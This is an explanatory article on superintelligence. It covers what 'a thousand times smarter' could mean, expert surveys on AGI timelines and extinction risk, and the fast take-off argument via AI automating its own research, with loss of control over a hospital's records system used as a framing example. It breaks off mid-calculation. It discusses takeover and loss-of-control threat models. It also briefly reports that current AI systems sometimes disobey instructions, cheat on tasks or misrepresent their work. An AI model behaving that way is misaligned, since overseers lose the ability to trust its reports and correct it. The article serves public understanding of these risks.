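# Superintelligent AI: how likely it is, and what a system "thousands of times smarter than humans" would mean for control of medical records and services

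## What "superintelligence" and "a thousand times smarter" mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers and company executives disagree about whether anyone will build it, and how soon. Most of them expect that if it comes, it will develop from today's AI models. Developers train these programs on very large amounts of text, images and other data, and the trained models can write prose, solve mathematical problems and produce software. Companies increasingly run them as AI agents, which can answer questions and also use software tools to take actions over many steps.

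An AI agent with full access to a hospital's electronic health records, the digital files of each patient's history, tests, prescriptions and care, can change them as well as read them. Loss of control would mean that the people responsible could no longer direct, correct or stop the agent or the service it runs. It is hard to say how much that danger depends on the agent's intelligence while the word "intelligence" remains vague, though two executives have put numbers on it. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, speaks of AI 10,000 times smarter than people. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, has written of a system 1,000 times smarter.

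### Superintelligence, AGI and narrow skill

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), describing a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* (2014) is slightly looser, requiring the machine to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, similarly describes a system that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing such systems until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

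"Virtually all" allows for a few things that people still do better. SoftBank News (2023), the company's own publication, used a stricter definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI, another name for superintelligence): AI that surpasses human intelligence "for every task and problem". A single weakness would disqualify a system under that definition. "All humans" could mean each person individually or humanity working together. The second standard is much higher, because large companies can do things that no individual can, such as design an airliner.

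Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence, and its definitions vary more. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The same essay cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes of "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to use a computer as a remote worker would, which falls somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. A forecast that AGI will arrive by some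 year therefore means little without the forecaster's definition.

Superintelligence means superiority in virtually all fields, so superhuman skill in one field does not qualify. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned from the best human games, then played against itself and soon beat every human player, but it could do nothing else. Mint reported that Elon Musk wrote "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" on 22 November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. One result in mathematics, however great, cannot establish superiority in virtually all fields. It would also be wrong to call today's models narrow in the way AlphaGo was, because one model writes, codes and does mathematics. Scott Alexander, a writer who thinks superintelligence is likely, calls the present stage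 "spiky" because AI is better than people at many things and worse at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he expects AI to pass the human level in its remaining weak areas too if improvement continues.

### Self-improvement, explosion and take-off

Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people in all such activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

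Researchers now call the underlying process recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, reprints a statement in which Amodei describes this as using AI "too autonomously" to build the next generation of AI systems. Amodei warns that AI may then improve faster than people can control it or adjust to it.

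Recursive self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion only if each round brings faster gains than the last. Even at a company that had fully automated its research, progress would be steady if every round brought gains at the same pace, and it could slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the one before.

"Take-off" means the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and a fast take-off lasts months or a few years. This term is also used loosely. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that "the takeoff has started", but conceded a few lines later that robots did not walk the streets and that people still died of disease. He evidently meant that a process had begun that he expected to end in superintelligence, which is compatible with a take-off of almost any length.

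### What Son and Wang said

Son's numbers go back at least to February 2017, when he spoke at the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms industry conference in Barcelona. He predicted that within 30 years a single computer chip would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000 (The Japan Times, 2017). Total Telecom (2017) reported the same number and Son's reasoning. He expected that by 2018 a processor would have more transistors than a human brain has neurons, which he put at 30 billion. He compared the IQ of 10,000 with a human average of 100, which makes the chip's IQ 100 times the average. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reported an IQ 1,000 times the human average. Reports of the same speech thus differ by a factor of ten, and nothing in the idea itself shows which number is more sensible. There is also no known rule for converting a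 transistor count into an IQ, whichever number Son gave.

In October 2023, SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son changed his measure of AI's intelligence. He told a SoftBank conference that AGI would arrive within ten years and be ten times more intelligent than all human intelligence combined (CNN, 2023). *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he expected AI of that level in 2030.

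The figure of 10,000 comes from SoftBank's annual meeting of 21 June 2024, where, according to AI News (2024), Son said that AI could be one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035. Reports of the meeting differ on whom he was comparing AI with. Arab News' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024) refers to "human capabilities" in general, while TechBullion, working from a live translation of Son's Japanese, refers to any human genius. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, refers to the most intelligent person on the planet. Translation may explain some of the difference. The difference matters because AI News also reports that Son rated a genius at up to ten times an average person, so 10,000 times a genius would be as much as 100,000 times the average.

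Taken literally, the 2024 claim is also far smaller than the 2023 one. If intelligence adds up across people, as "sum total" implies, ten times the sum for eight billion people is 80 billion times the intelligence of one average person, and Son expected this of mere AGI. A year later he reserved the word ASI, and the overturning of all conventional wisdom, for something 10,000 times smarter than a human, which is one eight-millionth of the 2023 figure. Nobody at the time seems to have taken this for a retreat, and it probably was not one, because Son appears to have used both "ten times" and "10,000 times" to mean "much".

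Son meant the claim as a forecast. In SoftBank Group's annual report, he called it "my view", gave it a horizon of about ten years and acknowledged that experts may differ. He described a network of AGI models that speed up their own evolution by stimulating each other, but when setting out the claim he did not say what unit the 10,000 refers to. He also has a large commercial interest in the prospect, and told the 2017 audience that he had bought the chip designer ARM because of the growth of computing power. More recently, Son (2026), in *CEO Message*, described superintelligence as the era in which AI "will far surpass human intelligence", a description that does not depend on a multiple.

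Wang's figure, by contrast, describes a hypothetical case. He posted his essay on X on 22 November 2026, in response to the claimed mathematical proof, and wrote that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him on a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", over which people may lose control. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* paraphrases him as saying it is hard to imagine a world in which humanity keeps control over such a system. Press accounts of the essay give no date by which AI would be 1,000 times smarter, no probability and no unit, and his worry would be the same if he had written "far smarter".

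Wang makes his actual forecasts in other sentences. He thinks it likely that AI will vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field, and he expects models to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence" but specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. If that is right, "smarter" and "more capable" are different things, and Wang's phrase applies one multiple to both. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a post from the next day in which he added that the path was not inevitable.

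### Why the number has no unit

The obvious unit to try is IQ, which Son used in 2017. An IQ score is in effect a rank, because psychologists calculate it by comparing a person's test result with those of a large sample. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15. A score of 115 then means that someone did better than about 84 per cent of people.

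This breaks down quickly at the top. On the usual bell curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would stand a little over six standard deviations above the average, at an IQ of about 195. Son's 10,000 lies 660 standard deviations above the average:

(10,000 − 100) / 15 = 660

An IQ score 1,000 times the average would be 100,000, or 6,660 standard deviations above the average. Psychologists would need people who score that high to calibrate a test for it, and no such people exist.

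Dividing one IQ by another is meaningless, even in the ordinary range. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, because zero on the scale does not mean no intelligence. Likewise, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is just the point at which water freezes. "A thousand times" requires a scale with a true zero, such as mass or length. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the step from AGI to superintelligence with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which multiplied explosive yields a thousandfold (*Situational Awareness*, chapter II, "From AGI to Superintelligence"). But physicists can state a bomb's yield in tons of TNT, and intelligence has no equivalent unit.

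Altman's formula for a model's intelligence does not give "a thousand times smarter" a meaning. Notes from the Circus quotes his remark that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If training used 10^25 arithmetic operations, the base-10 logarithm is 25. If the same operations are counted in trillions, it is 13. The ratio between two models' scores therefore depends on the unit chosen, so it can't measure how many times smarter one model is than the other. The difference between their scores stays the same in any unit, because a thousand times the resources always adds 3. The formula may still be useful as a rule of thumb for how progress depends on spending.

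Some critics go further and deny that intelligence is a quantity of any kind. Notes from the Circus argues that one can extrapolate along a scale only if equal steps on it represent equal amounts, and that nobody has shown this for intelligence. It cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who granted in 1923 that, for the purposes of testing, intelligence was whatever the tests tested. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects to picturing intelligence as a scale of power that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to AI. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that is limited by its need for knowledge that only observation and experiment can supply.

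Alexander bases his reply to Pinker on evidence that abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found a similar pattern in rats and in comparisons between animal species. Alexander also cites work on AI models by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in test scores, from grammar to software engineering. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many such tests into one index of capability, which Alexander calls an IQ-type number for AI. He also borrows a joke from a 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

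Alexander has the stronger argument about ranking. If most abilities rise together, it is meaningful to call one system more intelligent than another, and to ask whether AI will pass people. But a multiple depends on what is measured, as his own ship example shows. A ship 300 metres long is about 175 times as long as a person is tall, but at 100,000 tonnes it is more than a million times as heavy, so "how many times bigger?" has no answer until someone chooses between length and weight. Multiples on Epoch's index also depend on a choice, because its zero point is set by convention. Alexander does not claim a multiple, and his argument does not need one.

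### Speed, copies and quality

"A thousand times smarter" can still mean something if the speaker says which property is a thousand times greater. Bostrom's book distinguishes three: how fast a system thinks, how many minds work together, and how good the thinking is.

Speed is the easiest to measure, because anyone can time a system and a skilled person on the same task and check that the results are equally good. A year has 8,760 hours, so a mind that worked at 1,000 times human speed would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours. At Son's 10,000 times, it would need about 53 minutes. The Week's *Could artificial superintelligence spell the end of humanity?* reproduces a Forbes passage that describes problems being solved millions of times faster than people can solve them. However, only the thinking speeds up. If half the time in a project goes on waiting for laboratory results,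 a thousandfold increase in thinking speed makes the project only about twice as fast. Speed alone would still matter for oversight, because an agent that did a year's record-keeping overnight would leave hospital staff with a year's entries to check in the morning.

The number of copies can also be counted. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies at once as its chips allow. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with others, combines copies with speed. *The god in the machine*, an article in The Week, summarizes the scenario as a single AI system doing the work of 50,000 coders at 30 times their speed, which amounts to the labour of 1.5 million coders. Son's network of models that interact like neurons in a brain also fits this reading best, although he describes the result as smarter, not more numerous. The number of copies alone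 doesn't determine the output, because workers on one project have to coordinate and copies of one model tend to share its mistakes. A thousand copies that agree on a diagnosis are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent doctors who agree.

Most people take "smarter" to refer to quality, the ability to find ideas that slower or fewer ordinary minds would not reach at all. Aschenbrenner means this when he predicts systems "qualitatively smarter than you or I", and so does Amodei when he uses a Nobel Prize winner as a comparison. Both rank one mind above another without saying how much smarter it is.

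Chess comes closest to providing a scale for such comparisons. Federations calculate Elo ratings so that a lead of 400 rating points predicts ten game points won for every one lost, and a lead of 1,200 predicts a thousand to one. In that sense, one player can be a thousand times better than another. But the figure applies only to chess, and such extreme ratios are hard to check because distinguishing odds of 1,000 to one from odds of 10,000 to one takes many thousands of games. Most intellectual work has no opponent or final score. Examiners can write tests for it, but a perfect score shows only that a system's ability exceeds what the test can measure, and the examiners may be unable to write harder questions or mark the answers.

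How serious that is depends on the field. Mathematicians can check a proof they could not have found, and a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language, so people can recognise superhuman work in mathematics even though no one can express its quality as a multiple. A treatment plan is much harder to judge, because doctors can learn whether it was better than their own only from a fair comparison of what happens to patients over months or years.

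## What experts and forecasters estimate

Forecasts about superintelligence answer four separate questions: whether AI will match skilled people across intellectual work (AGI), when it will do so, how long after that superintelligence would follow, and how likely it is that people would then lose control of it or die out. News reports often merge the answers, but a person's view of when AGI will arrive doesn't determine how dangerous they think it would be. Someone who expects AGI by 2030, for example, can think extinction very unlikely.

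In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely it is that most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 per cent. Assuming this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. FRI sets a high bar for AGI, requiring the AI to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

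An expert who held exactly these two views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

This expert gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, and 2050 is the midpoint of only the futures in which it does. The expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent some time after 2050.

Multiplying a panel's median answers gives only an approximate result, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. In an invented panel of three, Ann gives AGI a 99 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Ben's two numbers are 80 and 30 per cent, and Carla's are 30 and 50. The medians are 80 and 50 per cent, as in the FRI example, and their product is 40 per cent. But multiplying each forecaster's own two numbers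 gives 79 per cent for Ann, 24 for Ben and 15 for Carla, so the panel's median chance of AGI by 2050 is 24 per cent. Some other sets of answers with the same two medians would give more than 40 per cent.

### When human-level AI might arrive

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is higher than AGI, because machines must outperform people rather than match them, but lower than superintelligence.

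*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers put a 50 per cent chance on machines reaching this level by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the first after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The date in that survey was 2042, a wait of 18 years, compared with 45 years in the 2016 survey.

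In the same survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50 per cent date was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. That is 56 years after the 2042 date for every task, even though an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too. Both questions concern what machines could do, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the gap. AI Impacts does not know why it is so large, but thinks that differences in definition and wording contribute. The date for occupations has also moved closer, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and now 2098. A news report could accurately cite either 2042 or 2098 from this survey as the date when researchers expect machines to overtake people.

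Both dates come from curves fitted to the respondents' answers, rather than simply being the middle answer. Each researcher supplies three points, for instance a 10 per cent chance by one year, 50 per cent by a later one and 90 per cent by a third. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analyst must then fit a smooth curve to each person's points and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. AI Impacts says it also varies the question, asking some people for the year that goes with a given probability and others for the probability that goes with a given year.

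The researchers in the fourth survey answered almost two years ago, a long time in this field. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a more recent but much smaller poll, which the news site Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI, and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those questioned, 22 per cent thought that AGI already existed, another 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 19 per cent in three to five years. Only 4 per cent thought it impossible. But 52 per cent thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those who expect AGI soon must also expect the breakthrough soon.

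The gap between 2026 and 2050 comes partly from definitions, since it is far easier to match a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks than to beat top professionals in every desk job, and partly from real disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FRI's panel, found that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting about imminent superintelligence. It also found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half, so a reader who knew which expert to trust would still face about half of the uncertainty.

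### How soon superintelligence would follow

Fewer surveys ask about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), based on a survey from 2012 and 2013, found that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Neither result shows that researchers expected a fast take-off, which would take far less than 30 years.

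AI Impacts tests opinion on a fast take-off by presenting an argument and asking how likely it is to be broadly correct. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces the 2023 version, which begins with AI systems doing nearly all research and development. Improvements in AI would then speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. In 2022 the median respondent rated the chance that the argument was right as "about even" (40 to 60 per cent). AI Impacts reported that 54 per cent of respondents chose "about even" or higher, compared with 51 per cent in 2016. Many of that 54 per cent picked the middle option, so the figure isn't the share who believed the argument.

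The shortest forecasts come from people who expect AI to automate its own development within a few years. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", the latest update (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The words "after all" suggest that the group had doubted the date for a time. The title gives a year without a probability, so it isn't comparable with a 50 per cent date from a survey, but the group clearly expects the explosion much sooner than most researchers expect even human-level AI.

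Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. A person can hold both views, since a modest chance of something very dangerous is enough to make it a leading risk. The interviewees disagreed widely on when recursive self-improvement might happen and how fast it would go.

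Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from today's systems to automated AI research, while academics more often saw large obstacles that only new ideas could remove. People at the companies told Field and colleagues that they had watched objections to fast progress fail one after another. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI and to the companies' need to impress investors. One academic feared that colleagues would treat anyone who raised an intelligence explosion as "a bit of a crackpot". Some interviewees added that people who believe in fast progress tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce such a divide even if working at a company changed nobody's mind. The sample included eleven current or former company researchers and nine academics, so the study can document the divide but can't show how wide it is across the field.

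Respondents to the Cybernews poll were more cautious in their estimates for superintelligence than for AGI. About 6 per cent thought that superintelligence already existed, 21 per cent expected it in six to ten years, and 13 per cent thought it could take more than 25 years. The poll also asked about recursive self-improvement, which Cybernews described as a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human involvement. Twenty-six per cent thought this already existed, and 21 per cent expected it within two years. Those who answered "already" may have been thinking of the first half of the description, because programmers at AI companies do use AI to build its successors.

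### How likely loss of control or extinction would be

The best-known survey estimate of extinction risk also comes from AI Impacts, which asks respondents how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in the fourth survey. The mean, which is more sensitive to very high answers, rose less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave a chance of at least 25 per cent.

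The 2023 question sets no deadline, so the answers cover the whole future. It also combines two outcomes, human extinction and permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment could mean a world in which everyone is alive but AI systems make all the important decisions, and a respondent who gave 10 per cent may have thought this far more likely than extinction. It is therefore wrong to say that AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone.

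Other surveys use lower thresholds for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. For 18 of those risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 per cent if business continued as usual. But the examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. FRI's panel also answered a question about catastrophe in late spring 2026. The question concerned an AI-caused disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Greek version of a Bloomberg column. Such a disaster would not be extinction, and people could cause it by misusing AI that was fully under their control.

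Individual researchers have also given probabilities, which drew wide attention in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI behave as people intend, replied that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from the models then available to be low. The summary at the top of L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) misstates his estimate, attributing it to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and placing the danger in "this decade". Hubinger's window runs to about 2036, so the summary leaves out more than half of it.

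Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high, in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research.

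Higher estimates come with different conditions. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of the development of AI smarter than humans. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no period for the estimate in his Palisade interview. It also mentions Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's overall estimate could be much lower, because it would include the chance that governments or companies do act. If he thought there was a 50 per cent chance of action, and that action would remove the risk entirely, his estimate would fall to 35 per cent.

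All these estimates concern extinction, which is narrower than loss of control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" that loss of control could be catastrophic and irreversible and could come very soon, but he gave no probability. Loss of control could also be much smaller than what he described, such as one confined to a single hospital's records system. No survey described here asked how likely that is.

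### How reliable the estimates are

None of these groups is a random sample of people who understand AI. For its fourth survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 per cent. People who care about the future of AI may have been more willing to reply. In the 2023 survey, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance, but within each group those who replied may still have held different opinions from those who didn't. Portfolio also argues that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. If company researchers in general expect faster progress, as those in the interviews did, having too few of them would make the survey's dates too late.

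Selection bias is stronger in the interviews. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through their own contacts and earlier interviewees' recommendations. People who have written about an idea are more likely to take it seriously, though some had written to criticise it. Palisade's interviewers also approached people through personal contacts, and acknowledge that their sample is not representative.

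*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a Harvard survey that shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. The survey used a version of the AI Impacts question, and its respondents were attending a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, given by its co-author Nate Soares. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median before the talk was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had also changed the question, by asking people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and more than two years had passed since the researchers answered. But most people who attend a talk about AI causing human extinction are probably worried already.

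After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median had risen to the 60 to 80 per cent band. Nine of the fifteen people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. An hour's conversation can change a newcomer's estimate by more than the difference between AI researchers' 2023 and 2024 medians, so small changes in such estimates deserve little weight.

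Survey results also depend on whether researchers are asked for a probability or for their main concern. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio compares with the AI Impacts results, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is consistent with a median estimate of 10 per cent, because a researcher can think the risk is that high and still be more concerned about something else. Either figure alone would mislead a politician who wanted to know whether AI researchers are worried about extinction.

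Past forecasts are a more direct test, and AI has often gained particular skills sooner than recent forecasts predicted. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, more than a decade earlier than users of the forecasting website Metaculus had predicted in 2021. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey in which people predicted the best score that AI would reach by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. OpenAI's model o3 had already beaten the median prediction by the end of 2024, with a score of 24 per cent. The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026 may become another example. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2025 FRI's median expert gave only a 60 per cent chance that AI would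 solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040.

Forecasts of superintelligence, by contrast, have been too early. In the 1965 paper that introduced the intelligence explosion, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Later experts have revised their forecasts in both directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076 in three years, while newly contacted researchers gave 2060. But the 2019 respondents expected many individual achievements sooner than the 2016 respondents had. They gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey.

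The recent misses are good evidence that forecasters underestimate how fast AI improves at tests, especially in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about when AI will do every task better than people, because that date depends on the hardest tasks, where progress may be slow even if test scores rise quickly elsewhere. Some forecasts are also nearly impossible to judge. The researchers in 2016 gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years. It did not arrive in that time, which is the outcome they thought most likely, so the result barely tests their estimate. Nobody can check a probability of human extinction against past cases, because there are none.

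*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) suggests that having the same information is unlikely to be enough to make experts agree. The researchers used AI models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast had argued about the risks of AI between 2018 and early 2026. The models split each argument into premises and labelled each premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed.

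On extinction and similar risks, claims about causes made up 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements but only 29 per cent of the premises. Forecasts made up 26 per cent of the disagreements and 11 per cent of the premises, while present facts made up 19 per cent of the disagreements and 39 per cent of the premises. Value judgments accounted for only 11 per cent of the disagreements, so most of the optimists were not people who cared less about extinction. The podcast's guests are not a random sample, and speakers may keep their real reasons to themselves. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models had extracted, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues do, however, cite an earlier project that used a very different method, bringing opposing experts together for months, and reached a similar result.

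One pair in the study who disagree are Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks people exaggerate the risk of catastrophe, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what the technology can do today. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with time to develop countermeasures as problems appear. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and keep improving, and he thinks people would get no second chance after a failure. Much of their disagreement about danger therefore comes from how quickly they expect superintelligence to emerge.

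## The case for a fast take-off

The case for a fast take-off rests on recursive self-improvement, an idea that goes back to Good. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a detailed recent version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, released on 28 September 2026. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, his fellow neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think AI progress could speed up so much that years of advances would take months or less, but they describe the evidence for this as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

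### The argument step by step

AI research is intellectual work. Researchers at an AI company think of ways to train a better model, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results, nearly all of it on computers. Good's argument started from a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity, but the modern version requires only one that is excellent at AI research. Such a system could start the process even if it was poor at law or medicine, and its successors could acquire those skills.

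AI can come to do AI research, and it already does part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change at one company. Until 2023 its staff wrote code much as people at any technology company did. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected a similar progression to continue. AI would first make programmers faster, then handle parts of a research project under human direction, and finally run complete research cycles by itself. One company researcher said a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at AI research.

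Chan and colleagues argue that companies may automate AI research before most other work because it is mainly digital, its success is often easy to measure, and whoever automates it gains an advantage over competitors. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's and have plenty of data about it. In 2023 the best systems could complete only research tasks that take an expert seconds, but now they complete some that take hours or days. If the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete projects that take experts months. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative and note that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done.

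The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out milestones from an "automated coder", which fully automates programming, to superintelligence. An important milestone in between is the "superhuman AI researcher". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This definition is useful because applying it doesn't require measuring intelligence.

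A company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has one. Chan and colleagues estimate how many it could run by counting tokens, the fragments of words that a language model produces. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day:

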